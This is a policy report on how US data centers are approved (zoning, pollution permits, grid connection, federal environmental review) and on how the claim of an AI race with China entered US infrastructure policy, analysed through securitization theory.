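# How the claim of an AI race with China changes the approval of data centers and power supply in the United States

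## How a data center is ordinarily approved in the United States

A data center is a building or campus that houses computer servers and the equipment that powers and cools them. Technology companies use the largest ones to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. To build and operate a data center in the United States, a developer needs the consent of a county or city, state agencies, an electric utility and sometimes the federal government. Since 2025 the federal government has tried to speed up this process. One of its arguments is that the United States will lose a decisive contest with China unless it builds AI infrastructure (data centers and the power plants and grid equipment that supply them) faster than it does now. This report calls that argument the race claim.

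The claim of an AI race appears in the title of the administration's main policy document. In July 2025 the Trump administration released *Winning the AI Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which promotes a rapid buildout of data centers, and the president issued an executive order on faster federal permits alongside it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* (2025). Scholars of international relations call it securitization when people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival, so that measures outside the normal rules seem justified. Recognizing such a measure requires knowing the normal rules, which for data centers are much more local than the argument in Washington suggests.

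### What a 500-megawatt site needs

A hypothetical developer wants to build a 500-megawatt campus on 500 acres of private farmland in a rural Virginia county. Northern Virginia is the largest data center market in the world, and JLARC, the state legislature's audit body, examined the industry at length in *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024). By JLARC's figures, a Virginia town of 10,000 people uses about 10 megawatts, so the campus would draw as much power as 50 such towns, and it would do so almost constantly. Roughly half of a data center's electricity runs the computers and about 40% cools them (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid*, 2026).

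Data centers often use water for cooling. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Water* (2026) cites an International Energy Agency estimate that a 100-megawatt US data center consumes about as much water a day as 2,600 households. At that rate, the invented 500-megawatt campus would consume about as much as 13,000 households. Its actual use could be much higher or lower, depending on the cooling system. JLARC found that most Virginia data center buildings used no more water in 2023 than a large office building, but one used 243 million gallons.

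The campus also needs backup power for grid outages, and data centers in Virginia nearly always use diesel generators for this. The median site there has 35 of them, and the average site is less than a tenth the size of this campus.

No public body has to approve a private loan or investment in a data center, even one as large as Project Bolt, a proposed campus of 18 buildings on 700 acres in Pennsylvania with a reported cost of $15 billion. Public support ordinarily comes through the tax code. In 2024, 34 states exempted data centers from sales tax, and Virginia's exemption saved the industry $928 million in the 2023 fiscal year.

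A data center building takes 12 to 18 months to construct, according to JLARC, and a large campus can take up to seven years, with work on the next building often starting as the previous one finishes. A one-year approval may therefore delay the developer little if other work can continue in the meantime, but a six-year approval could delay the project much more.

### The county decides on the land

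Local zoning rules divide a county into zones and list what owners may build in each. In some zones, a data center is a "by-right" use, which needs no special approval. In others, it needs a special permit, which the county's elected board grants or refuses, often after a public hearing. Where the rules prohibit data centers, the developer must ask the board to rezone the land, and rezoning always requires a hearing.

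In this example, the site is farmland and its owner needs a rezoning, which the county board of supervisors can approve or reject. The board can consider what the developer offers in return, such as lower buildings or a wider strip of empty land along the boundary. The review is meant to keep industrial buildings away from people who would suffer from the noise, the traffic and the sight of them, but counties have not always managed this. JLARC found that 29% of operating data center properties were within 200 feet of land zoned for housing.

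The Code of Virginia's *Siting of data centers; site assessment* (2026) now requires a developer who seeks a rezoning or special permit for a site of 100 megawatts or more to first submit a study of the site's noise at homes and schools within 500 feet. The county may also require a study of the effects on water, farmland, parks, historic sites and forest. The local utility must describe the substations and line voltage the site will need.

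Residents can speak at the hearing, and they can vote the board out. The Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), an advocacy group, says local zoning is often a community's best chance to influence a project, and sometimes its only one. That chance is much smaller where data centers are a by-right use, because the board doesn't vote on them.

Neighbors who lose can sue, usually by arguing that the local government did not follow the required procedure. In one Virginia case, described in Arnold & Porter's *Fast-Tracked but Not Frictionless* (2026), the court invalidated three data center rezonings because the county had advertised the ordinances before the public could inspect them. Developers also sue, mostly against counties that have temporarily stopped approving data centers. No national deadline applies to this process, and the time a rezoning takes varies with the county and the strength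 of the opposition.

### State agencies issue most of the pollution permits

The generators need an air permit. The federal Clean Air Act requires anyone building a new stationary source of pollution above certain limits to get a construction permit first, through a program called New Source Review. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) writes the federal requirements, and state or local agencies issue most of the permits. In Virginia, that agency is the Department of Environmental Quality.

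Air permit requirements depend heavily on whether the site counts as a "major" or a "minor" source of pollution. A new data center in an area with clean air can emit up to 250 tons of a regulated pollutant a year before the major-source rules apply, according to Trinity Consultants' *Powering the Next Generation of Data Centers*; in areas that fail federal air standards, the threshold is 100 tons or less. These thresholds apply to what the equipment could emit, even if it will emit much less. A developer can stay under the threshold by accepting an enforceable cap, for instance on the hours that the generators run. The site is then called a "synthetic minor source", according to Gibson Dunn's *EPA Launches Clean Air Act Resource for Data Centers*.

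The invented developer would try hard to qualify as a minor source, because minor permits come faster and with fewer conditions. It probably wouldn't qualify if it planned to run the whole campus on its own gas turbines. Major sources also need an operating permit under Title V of the Clean Air Act, which they must renew at least every five years.

The public's role in minor permits is less clear. S&P Global reported in August 2026 that federal rules require states to give notice and hold hearings before issuing these permits, though EPA was then proposing to drop the requirement. But the Virginia Conservation Network complains in *Data Center Siting & Transparency* that the minor permits for more than 13,000 backup generators in Virginia require no public hearing. Practice seems to differ from the rule. Industry groups told EPA that it had never clearly explained how public participation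 should work, which may be part of the reason.

JLARC estimates that data center generators account for under 4% of nitrogen oxide emissions in Northern Virginia in an ordinary year. In a long regional blackout, if every site ran its generators up to the legal maximum, they would emit about half as much nitrogen oxide as the region normally emits from all sources in a year.

The Clean Air Act also lets "any person" sue over a violation of an emission standard after notifying the government. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, has sued xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, under this provision over more than 33 gas turbines that the NAACP says lack the necessary permits. Arnold & Porter reports that the Justice Department has asked the court to dismiss the suit on national-security grounds.

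A data center's water supply and wastewater involve additional utilities and agencies. Public water systems supply about 97% of the water that US data centers use on site, so the developer normally applies to the local utility. The state regulates how much water the utility may take from a river or aquifer, and in Virginia these withdrawal permits last at most 15 years. Used cooling water usually goes to the municipal sewage works, which can limit what it accepts. A site that discharges directly into a river needs its own federal discharge permit, which a state agency issues in 47 states. Construction on more than an acre also needs stormwater controls if the runoff reaches federally protected waters.

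Finally, suppose the campus's access road crosses a stream and a wetland. Placing soil or rock there requires a permit under section 404 of the Clean Water Act, and in most states the US Army Corps of Engineers decides whether to grant it. The Corps has a general permit for projects that destroy no more than half an acre of protected water. Larger projects need an individual permit, which requires a site-specific evaluation. The Corps issued only 21 individual permits for data centers between 2009 and July 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. A developer who needs a section 404 permit often also needs a section 401 certificate, in which the state confirms that the discharge will meet water quality requirements. A state can block the federal permit by withholding the certificate, though the permitting law of December 2026 reduces this power. Neighbors can also bring citizen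 suits under the Act.

### Who controls the connection to the grid

The Federal Power Act divides electricity regulation between the federal government and the states. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), an independent federal agency, regulates wholesale power and transmission between states (the high-voltage lines that carry power over long distances). It also sets the terms on which power plants connect to those lines. The states regulate retail sales, the siting of power plants and transmission within a state, according to *FERC Issues Order Clarifying Data Center and Large Load Interconnection Procedures* by Haskell, Snyder and colleagues.

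A 500-megawatt data center straddles that line. It buys power as a retail customer, so the state utility commission approves its rates. But it is far too big for local distribution lines, and data centers of several hundred megawatts typically connect directly to the transmission system, which FERC regulates. FERC has had standard rules for connecting power plants since 2003. No federal standard existed for connecting large customers, or "large loads", when the Energy Secretary proposed one in October 2025.

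The invented developer applies to the utility that owns the lines. The utility's engineers study whether the grid could carry another 500 megawatts during the few hours a year when it is under most strain, usually the hottest summer afternoons and the coldest winter nights. If it could not, the campus has to wait for new equipment, so that it doesn't cause blackouts for other customers. PJM, the regional grid operator, runs the transmission system for more than 65 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C., and includes data center demand in its own plans for new lines. According to JLARC, it is less certain whether a Virginia utility may also turn a customer away because there are too few power plants.

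If the connection needs a major new transmission line, Virginia's utility commission, the State Corporation Commission, hears a formal case. The utility has to show that the line is needed and that its route limits harm to scenery, historic places, health and the environment. Residents can testify. The county can join as a party, call experts and cross-examine the utility's witnesses, but it cannot veto the line, because the commission's approval overrides the county's plan. A party that loses can appeal to the courts, as it can with a FERC decision.

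Connecting to the grid is probably the longest wait. Lawson and colleagues write that grid works typically take several years longer to build than data centers. JD Supra's *The DATA Act of 2026 and the Future of Data Center Development* reports that a figure of five to ten years to connect new facilities came up at a House committee hearing, but this rough figure does not separate customers from power plants. Even so, Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) judges that the United States has one of the fastest times to power in the world.

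Some developers try to avoid the wait by building their own power plant on site. This replaces one set of approvals with another. The site needs a bigger air permit and may need a gas pipeline, which requires a certificate from FERC if it is part of the interstate system. Developers intend to power about a quarter of planned data center capacity this way, according to an industry count cited by Lawson and colleagues. Only 2.2% of that announced on-site power was running by mid-2026.

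### When federal environmental review applies

When people complain about permits, they usually have the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) in mind. It requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their decisions before making them. It does not require agencies to choose the least harmful option, and it imposes no duty on a private company that needs nothing from the federal government.

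A data center needs federal environmental review only if the federal government is involved in the project. The law professor Dan Farber lists the usual triggers in Legal Planet's *Data Center Permitting* (2025): federal money, federal land, or a federal permit such as the one for filling wetlands. The review then takes one of three forms. A categorical exclusion covers a class of actions that the agency has found to have no significant effects, so a project in that class normally needs no detailed study. If the agency is unsure whether the effects will be significant, it writes an environmental assessment, which is a shorter study. If it expects significant effects, it must write an environmental impact statement and take public comment on a draft.

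Only about one percent of NEPA analyses are environmental impact statements, according to the White House's Council on Environmental Quality (2025). The council's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) reports that the statements agencies finished in 2024 took a median of 2.2 years. A 2023 law set a two-year limit, and 39% of the statements completed since then have met it, according to CIRT, a construction industry group. Opponents can sue the agency for an inadequate study, which adds to the time. The repeal of the council's regulations and a Supreme Court ruling have made NEPA practice leaner since early 2025.

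The stream crossing is the only part of the invented campus that falls under federal permitting. If the road destroys less than half an acre of wetland, the general permit covers it and the Corps makes no individual study of the site. If it destroys more, the Corps must review its permit decision under NEPA, which may require an environmental assessment or, at worst, an environmental impact statement. Moving the road would very likely be cheaper for the developer than going through that review.

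Liu, Thornton and Stock (2026) point out in *Data Center Opponents Won't Be Thwarted by New US Permitting Law* that the vast majority of data centers stand on private land and need authorization from state and local authorities rather than federal agencies. The law of December 2026 has not changed that. Some states have their own review statutes, which can hold up a project. In June 2026, for example, the Minnesota Court of Appeals sent a data center case back because a city had not justified its decision to skip an impact statement. Faster federal review cannot speed up a site that needs no federal review, but it can help with the long power lines and interstate pipelines that serve the site, and with data centers on federal land.

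When officials announce that they have cleared a path for AI infrastructure, it helps to ask which hearing, study, permit or right to sue they bypassed, and for which sites. The race claim may not have caused the change, since a government that dislikes environmental review might have cut it anyway and mentioned China afterwards. The claim also needs evidence that China is racing, that it is close behind, and that a quicker decision in a Virginia county would affect the outcome.

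## Securitization theory and how to test it on infrastructure policy

The race claim is an argument about national security, and calling something a matter of national security can change what a government may do about it. Ole Wæver, a Danish scholar of international relations, developed securitization theory in the 1990s to explain how this happens. At the time, many of his colleagues wanted to widen the study of security beyond armies to include poverty, migration and the environment. Wæver thought they had not first asked what turns a problem into a security problem.

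Wæver argued in *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995) that the word "security" works as what philosophers call a "speech act", an utterance that does something as well as describing something. Making a promise, placing a bet and naming a ship are other examples. An official who calls a development a security problem claims a special right to use whatever means it takes to stop it.

### Actors, audiences and threats

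Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde, in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), turned this idea into a method for studying politics. A securitizing actor, usually someone in power, declares that something may not survive unless people act at once. The thing in danger, called the referent object, is often the state, but it can also be an economy, a religious community or an ecosystem. The actor asks an audience, which may be the public, a parliament or other officials, to accept measures outside the normal rules. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), an introduction to the theory, stresses that the declaration alone is only a "securitizing move". The move succeeds if the audience accepts it.

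The actor making the race claim might be the president, a cabinet secretary or the head of an AI company. The referent object is usually US security or US leadership in AI. The audience, which has to accept the claim before it can affect a decision, depends on the measure. It is Congress for a statute and a county board for a rezoning vote. In a lawsuit it is a judge, who can also defer to the claim without accepting it.

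Buzan and his co-authors also distinguish securitized issues from ordinary political ones, which governments handle under the usual rules and with public debate. A rezoning hearing is ordinary politics, even when residents strongly object. Issues can move between the two categories. Critical Legal Thinking points out that road accidents kill far more people each year than terrorism does. Yet governments have treated terrorism as an emergency since September 2001 while accepting road deaths as normal.

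According to Buzan and colleagues, a move is more likely to succeed if the speaker describes a threat to survival, a point of no return and a way out, if the speaker holds a position of authority, and if the threat resembles something that people already fear, such as tanks on a border. The race claim meets these conditions fairly well. It includes a point of no return (one side will soon win) and a way out (build faster), presidents make it, and China is a familiar rival.

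The race claim fits less well with Wæver's own definition of a security problem. He reserves the term for developments that could end a state's independence and so make every other political question irrelevant. He also sees security as a contest between opponents with wills of their own, and this is part of why pollution, which nobody intends, fits the definition poorly. China is such an opponent, but falling behind in AI does not in itself end a country's independence. To meet the definition, a speaker must also claim that the winner could use AI to dominate the loser, for instance through military or cyber power, and that claim needs its own evidence.

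### Why acceptance does not show that a threat is real

Wæver wrote that "something is a security problem when the elites declare it to be so", but he did not mean that the elites are right. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) explains that a successful securitization shows only that someone portrayed the threat persuasively. A government can securitize a real danger or an imaginary one, and it can also ignore a real one. If Congress accepts the race claim, that tells us nothing about how close China is, and calling the claim securitization does not refute it.

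This limit is sensible for a theory of politics but awkward for infrastructure policy. Skipping a hearing may be justified if Chinese developers are about to overtake American ones and a shortage of electricity is what holds the Americans back, but the theory cannot be used to determine whether either condition is true.

### Disputes about audiences, routines and emergencies

Stritzel (2007) found the framework vague and in tension with itself. For example, Wæver treated the utterance itself as the act in 1995, but the 1998 book made success depend on the audience. If the audience has to agree, the word "security" has much less effect on its own.

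The political scientist Thierry Balzacq argued in 2005 that the success of a securitizing move depends on the audience. It succeeds when listeners are ready to believe it, the circumstances support it and the speaker has enough power over them. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025), a conceptual paper about artificial general intelligence, makes the related argument that people accept abstract threats more easily than threats that conflict with their own experience. If so, the race claim should persuade more people at a congressional hearing about future superhuman AI than in a county where residents can hear a data center's generators. The paper offers no measurements, but researchers can check this against local votes and lawsuits.

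Vuori defends the older reading. He thinks scholars can study speech acts and still take context seriously, and that doing so keeps responsibility on the people who invoke security. This matters for emergency orders because an official signs them.

A group of scholars around Didier Bigo, often called the Paris School, objects to the focus on speeches. Balzacq, Bigo and colleagues (2010) agree with Wæver that people construct security problems, but argue that his followers pay too much attention to professional politicians and too little to everyday practices, technical systems and history. On this view, a visa database may do more to construct a security problem than an address to the nation. The approval of data centers consists largely of routines such as forms, checklists, deadlines and engineering studies. An agency can shorten a comment period without anyone mentioning China, and a scholar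 who read only speeches would miss the change.

The Paris School's point also makes it harder to say what counts as exceptional. In Wæver's account, rulers claim the right to set aside the normal rules. American emergency powers seldom work this way, because Congress writes most of them into ordinary statutes in advance, so an official who uses one is following the rules. Hardly anything in US energy policy is exceptional if every lawful emergency order counts as normal, but the term becomes too broad to be useful if it covers every shortened deadline.

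A workable standard is to call a measure exceptional if it suspends or bypasses a hearing, study, permit or right to sue that would ordinarily apply to that kind of project. A law that shortens reviews for all projects, from highways to solar farms, changes the normal rules instead, though it may remove more oversight than an emergency order does.

Alarming language does not guarantee extraordinary measures. *Politics for the day after tomorrow* (2012) found that debates on climate change often use apocalyptic images but mostly lead to risk management and rarely to extraordinary measures.

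Corry's *Securitisation and 'riskification'* (2012) distinguishes threats from risks. A threat directly endangers something's survival, and the response is defense. A risk is a condition that could lead to harm later, and the response is precaution and long-term management. Suppose an official wants to keep an old power plant open. If she argues that the country needs its electricity to beat China, she is describing a threat. If she argues that the grid may run short on the coldest winter nights, she is describing a risk, which doesn't require an enemy. Either argument could support the same order, so we can't tell from the order's effect on the plant which argument persuaded anyone.

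Scholars also disagree about whether securitization is bad. Wæver generally preferred desecuritization, the return of an issue to ordinary politics, a position he summed up as "less security, more politics". His main example was Eastern Europe during the Cold War, where communist governments treated almost any contact with the West as a threat to their survival. Western negotiators tried to turn these supposed threats into matters both sides could handle by ordinary means. In 1989 even the rulers' own elites stopped accepting their appeals to security.

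Critics reply that some dangers deserve emergency treatment, usually citing climate change, for which they think normal politics is too slow. This objection also applies to AI. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This declaration is also a securitizing move, with humanity as the referent object, and it could justify emergency powers to stop data centers as easily as the race claim justifies powers to build them. Lene Hansen, who works in Wæver's tradition, raises the separate objection that a theory about powerful speakers can overlook people who are in danger and cannot safely speak.

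### What studies of AI have found

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells read 25 American texts on AI from government bodies, technical and scientific organizations, and two news outlets, CNN and *The New York Times*. They tagged passages with 30 codes, such as "adversary" and "regulation", and counted how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together. The government texts fell into two broad groups, which match Corry's distinction. A report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president, referred to China 696 times. "Militarization" made up 10.7% of its tags and "regulation" 3.3%. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the figures were 1.6% and 20.3%. The scientific organizations more often described a danger to humanity as a whole.

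The two researchers suspect that an institution's job and the party in power both affect its language, but they had too few texts to settle this. "Security" was their most common code, which is unsurprising because they selected government reports that explicitly discussed security, technological risks or emerging threats. The contrast between the commission and the White House is more informative, since both texts were selected by the same criteria.

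Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, compared official AI policy texts from the United States, the European Union and China, dated 2023 to 2025. They moved a window of 15 words through the texts and recorded which terms appeared in it together. They then scored each pair by how much more often its terms met than chance would predict:

NPMI(x, y) = ln[p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))] / −ln p(x, y)

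Here p(x) is the share of windows that contain the term x, and p(x, y) is the share that contain both terms. A score of 0 means the terms appear together as often as they would by chance, and 1 means they only appear together. In the EU texts, "safety" had its strongest link with "health" (0.52). In the American texts, the strongest link was with "robustness" (0.38), and in the Chinese texts, where one word means both safety and security, it was with "stability" (0.24). Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use a shared vocabulary to regulate different things: a product that needs a certificate in the EU, a system that has to work reliably in the United States, and a part of the social order in China.

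The study makes the useful broader point that once leaders accept a threat, existing institutions translate it into whatever procedures they already have. Its American result is shakier. By the study's own count, "robustness" appeared in only 15 of the overlapping windows in the US texts. A single use of a word is enough to fill 15 windows, so the link may come from one sentence. The only American document the study names is Biden's 2023 order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, and neither China nor energy is among the most central American terms it lists. The study therefore provides little evidence about the race claim in its current form.

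Chinese officials also securitize AI. In *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, Zeng (2021) examined official statements and argued that the central government uses security language to mobilize local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. He warned that this could backfire by making the country's AI industry more nationalistic and inward-looking. This language could also strengthen the race claim in Washington, because a speech meant to get a Chinese province to spend money can look like a threat to Americans.

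Other researchers have found motives and themes besides fear. *Artificial Intelligence Beyond Automation* sorted 44 academic, policy and media documents from 2019 to 2025 into three main patterns, one of which presents AI as an opportunity for human development and economic growth. Schmid, Pham and Ferl (2024), in *Trust in artificial intelligence*, studied how US, Chinese and EU documents on AI help produce "ontological security", a stable sense of identity. A president who promises to win the race may be appealing to national pride or the hope of jobs as much as to fear of China.

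*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) makes the boldest prediction, which is that policymakers who equate AI leadership with national security create "a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation". Word counts cannot test this because they show what people said about AI, not what then happened to the rules.

### Three tests for an order, a rule or a law

Testing that prediction on data centers means asking whether each legal instrument mentions the race, whether it legally depends on an emergency, and whether it would probably exist anyway.

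An instrument passes the **text test** if its own text gives rivalry with China or national security as a reason. For a statute, the relevant text is its findings and statement of purpose, and for a regulation it is the explanation the agency publishes with it. Press releases and speeches do not count. Whether the text names a rival also matters, because "national security" alone can refer to many things besides China. An instrument that passes contains a securitizing move. This is weak evidence that the move had any effect, because drafters can add a sentence about security to almost anything. They can also leave out the real reason if they expect a court to prefer another one.

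The **legal test** is whether the government's authority depends on a finding of emergency or of a danger to security. An instrument passes if the official could not act without the finding. For example, an energy secretary's order for a power plant to run passes if the statute allows such orders only in an emergency. An agency usually needs no such finding to shorten its own comment period. Instruments that pass come closest to securitization in Wæver's sense, because officials gain a power by declaring a danger. But an emergency order based on an electricity shortage also passes, and it may have nothing to do with the claim of a race with China. It also matters whether a judge can question the finding or must accept the official's word.

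The **counterfactual test** is whether the change would probably have happened without the race claim. There are three obvious rival explanations. Business groups and politicians of both parties have campaigned for faster permits for years. An administration that favors coal and gas has its own reasons to keep those plants open. Technology companies and utilities lobby for measures that save them time or money. To choose between these explanations, it helps to know whether someone proposed the same measure before officials began to talk about the race, who asked for it, and whether it also covers mines, pipelines and highways. If it does, AI is less likely to be the main cause.

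This last test is the hardest of the three, and it can give only a probable answer. Even if other people had wanted a measure for decades, the race claim may have brought it forward by a year, widened it or won it a few votes. But this test comes closest to showing whether people accepted the claim. A senator who votes for faster permits because his state produces gas has not necessarily accepted that the country is in a race.

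### The tests applied to the Alaska pipeline

The tests can give conflicting results, as an older energy project shows. In 1969 oil companies applied to build an 800-mile pipeline across Alaska. Environmental groups sued under NEPA, then a new law, and a federal court halted the project in 1970. In February 1973 an appeals court blocked it again because the route needed a wider strip of public land than an old leasing law allowed. Congress responded with the Trans-Alaska Pipeline Authorization Act, which President Nixon signed in November 1973. It directed federal officials to issue the permits without further NEPA review and let opponents sue only on narrow grounds, such as a violation of the Constitution.

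The act passes the text test. In its findings, Congress declared that early delivery of Alaskan oil was in the national interest because of shortages at home and "increasing dependence upon insecure foreign sources". The findings describe a danger from abroad, although in Corry's terms it is closer to a risk than a threat, since the act names no enemy.

The pipeline case fails the legal test. Congress used its ordinary power to legislate, and no official had to declare an emergency before issuing the permits. The permits would have been just as valid without the sentence about foreign oil. Yet opponents of the pipeline lost most of their access to the courts, so a measure can fail the legal test and still reduce oversight.

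The result of the counterfactual test is mixed. Nixon signed the act a month after Arab oil producers imposed an embargo on the United States. But the Senate had already voted in July to exempt the pipeline from further NEPA review, with Vice President Agnew breaking a 49–49 tie, so the embargo was not necessary for the exemption to pass there. Oil companies and Alaskan politicians had also been pressing for the pipeline for years. However, the worry about foreign oil was older than the embargo, and it could have decided the tied vote by changing one senator's mind. Without that worry, the companies would probably still have built the pipeline eventually, but its opponents might well have kept their right to sue.

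## How the race claim entered US infrastructure policy

The race claim has three parts: China is a rival, the contest is decisive, and the United States needs to build faster. American politicians and executives used these parts separately before the Trump administration combined them in July 2025.

### The Senate hearings of 2023 and 2024

In the Senate's early hearings on AI, speakers used competition with China as an argument about regulation. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) examined six hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and about 15 hours of testimony. She sorted the witnesses by the interest they represented, such as the technology industry or academia, then grouped passages of one to six lines from the hearings into recurring themes.

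Industry witnesses repeatedly said that AI would bring enormous benefits and that nobody could stop it, and senators often agreed. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, compared AI development to a gold rush and doubted that a pause would happen. Leach calls the remaining theme "AI nationalism", the belief that American companies are building technology that promotes the country's values and interests. For example, Rijul Gupta, the head of the AI company DeepMedia, cautioned senators against adopting Chinese-style regulation. William Dally, chief scientist at the chip company Nvidia, wanted them to weigh security concerns against preserving the US lead. Senator Chris Coons worried that China was designing AI to reinforce the values of its Communist Party.

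The study is good evidence that these arguments circulated in the Senate, but not of how common they were. Leach gives examples of each theme but no counts, and her paper contains two different totals for the witnesses, 21 and 16. None of the statements she quotes under AI nationalism concerns electricity or building permits. The witnesses who mentioned China or the US lead mostly wanted light regulation of AI itself.

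### Biden attached conditions to speed

On January 14, 2025, six days before he left office, President Biden issued an order that linked international competition to data center construction. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), directed the Defense and Energy departments to look for at least three sites each on federal land to lease to companies for "frontier" data centers. These are data centers that could train models about as good as the best of their time.

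Biden's first reason was national security. He wrote that AI mattered for military operations, intelligence and cybersecurity, and that building it at home would prevent dependence on other countries' infrastructure and help keep powerful systems away from adversaries. He added that competitors were already "racing to take the lead". The order therefore passes the text test, although its statement of purpose names no country. It fails the legal test because Biden declared no emergency and used his ordinary authority over federal agencies.

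Biden wanted the construction permits issued by the end of 2025, construction started by January 1, 2026, and the sites at full capacity by the end of 2027. To meet this tight timetable, he relied mainly on staff and planning. Agencies had to assign people to the environmental reviews and write one general study of data centers' effects that each site's review could reuse. They were also to prefer sites with clean air and no protected waters nearby, because these would need fewer permits.

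In return for the land, developers had to accept conditions. The most demanding required them to secure enough new clean generation to match their electricity use hour by hour. Many companies match their use over a whole year, which lets them burn gas at night and make up for it by buying extra solar power at noon. Under Biden's terms, they would have needed clean power at night too, for instance from nuclear plants, batteries or gas plants that capture at least 90% of their carbon dioxide.

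Developers had to sign an agreement with the government's AI Safety Institute to cooperate on testing the models they built there for national-security and other serious risks. They also had to pay for the environmental reviews and any new power lines, so that other electricity customers would not. The labor condition was weaker because union agreements, apprenticeships and prevailing wages together made up one of sixteen considerations for choosing among bids, and the two departments could ignore any consideration they did not think served national defense, national security or the public interest.

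Biden defended some of these conditions with the same appeal to competition, so fear of losing to a rival can evidently justify more requirements on a data center as well as fewer. He wrote that the United States must not be surpassed in its support for clean energy technology, and the White House's *Statement by President Biden on the Executive Order on Advancing U.S. Leadership* (2025) presented the clean power as an advantage "in the context of strategic competition abroad". The safety tests were also partly a security measure.

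The order's conditions probably never bound a developer. They applied only to the leased federal sites, and President Trump revoked the order on July 23, 2025, about three weeks after the departments' June 30 deadline for choosing the winning bids. The same document set out his own plan for faster federal permits, with no conditions on labor, clean power or AI safety.

### Companies named China and a date

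Trump issued the first AI order of his second term on January 23, 2025, three days after taking office. Its goal was to "sustain and enhance America's global dominance", whereas Biden had mostly written of leadership. The stated threat was domestic. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* recounts that Trump dismissed AI safeguards as dangers to American technological leadership. The order also called for an AI action plan, and the White House asked the public what should go into it. The White House (2025) reports that it received more than 10,000 comments. Google, Anthropic, the Business Roundtable and several think tanks were among the respondents, according to Just Security.

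OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, put Trump's sentence about global dominance at the top of its submission in March. Biden had not named the competitors he referred to, but OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". It asked for a plan under which American-led, democratic AI would prevail over China's authoritarian AI. Google was less specific, but it told the government that "policy decisions will determine the outcome" of a global competition in AI.

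OpenAI also connected China to energy in an opinion piece for Fox News. It listed China's strategic advantages, beginning with an authoritarian state's ability to quickly gather data, energy, skilled people and the enormous sums needed to build a domestic chip industry. A reader could conclude that American companies needed help with power and money because their Chinese rivals were getting it.

### The AI Action Plan put the parts together

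In July 2025, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*. In its preface, Trump called unchallenged technological dominance "a national security imperative" at a time when global competitors were racing to exploit AI. The chapter on infrastructure contrasts American energy capacity, which it describes as stagnant since the 1970s, with the rapidly growing grid of China, the main competitor. The plan concludes that AI dominance depends on changing this trend, which requires simpler permits, a stronger grid and more workers.

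On its AI website, under the heading *AI Action Plan*, the administration says the race should be decisive because the country with the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and gain the economic and security benefits. Trump's press secretary told reporters that Trump considered winning the race "non-negotiable" (The Washington Times, 2025).

This argument made slow permitting a security problem. Developers lose money when an environmental review takes two years, and that is an ordinary complaint about government. But if China is adding power plants during those two years and only one country can win the race, the delay also endangers the United States. The plan is a statement of policy and could not shorten any review, but it gave agencies and Congress a reason to do so.

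The plan includes much of what the companies wanted on permits and power. Trump's permitting order of the same day also directed the Commerce Department to offer loans, grants and tax incentives for qualifying data center projects. This overlap is weak evidence that the companies caused the policy. Biden had ordered faster permits two months before OpenAI's submission, and the 10,000 comments probably included a request for almost anything the government might have decided to do.

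The companies also repeated the government's arguments. In September, OpenAI (2025) published an infrastructure blueprint that gave "challenging permitting processes" as one reason other countries could build factories faster than the United States. In an October letter to the White House science office, OpenAI (2025) repeated the plan's comparison of the two power systems and reported that China added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, while the United States added 51. A gigawatt would supply two campuses the size of the hypothetical one in Virginia. OpenAI argued that the shortage of electricity threatened the American advantage in AI and asked the government to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers.

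### The claim in later orders and in Congress

After July 2025, presidential orders on AI routinely opened with the race. In November, Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a federal program that uses AI for scientific research. The order, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order*, begins by placing America in "a race for global technology dominance". In December, he directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. That order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), again tied AI leadership to national and economic security.

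In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, whose supporters warned that the country would otherwise lose the AI race to China. The ban did not become law. In Buzan and Wæver's terms, the securitizing move, here the warning about China, had failed with Congress, the audience that could have enacted the ban. Trump's December order pursued a similar goal without needing a vote in Congress.

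The tone of the claim changed in 2026. In his June 2 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), Trump declared that the United States "continues to lead the world" in AI, partly because it refuses "overly burdensome regulation". That fall he said that the country was ahead of China and everyone else and that he wanted to keep it that way. He also said there would probably be no second place, according to *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026). Officials can therefore ask for fewer rules whether they say the country is behind or ahead.

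Some members of Congress made the opposite appeal. In early December 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders declared AI a "national emergency" and called on Congress to pause the most advanced systems. This is also a securitizing move, but Sanders identified the technology as the threat and slowing down as the remedy.

| Speaker | What is in danger | Stated threat | Date given | Requested measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
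| Biden, January 2025 | US security, competitiveness and AI leadership | Unnamed competitors take the lead | Sites running by the end of 2027 | Federal land and faster permits, with conditions |
| Trump, January 2025 | US global dominance | Existing AI safeguards | None for the race | An action plan |
| OpenAI, March 2025 | US leadership and democratic AI | China overtakes the United States | 2030 | A plan that keeps American AI ahead |
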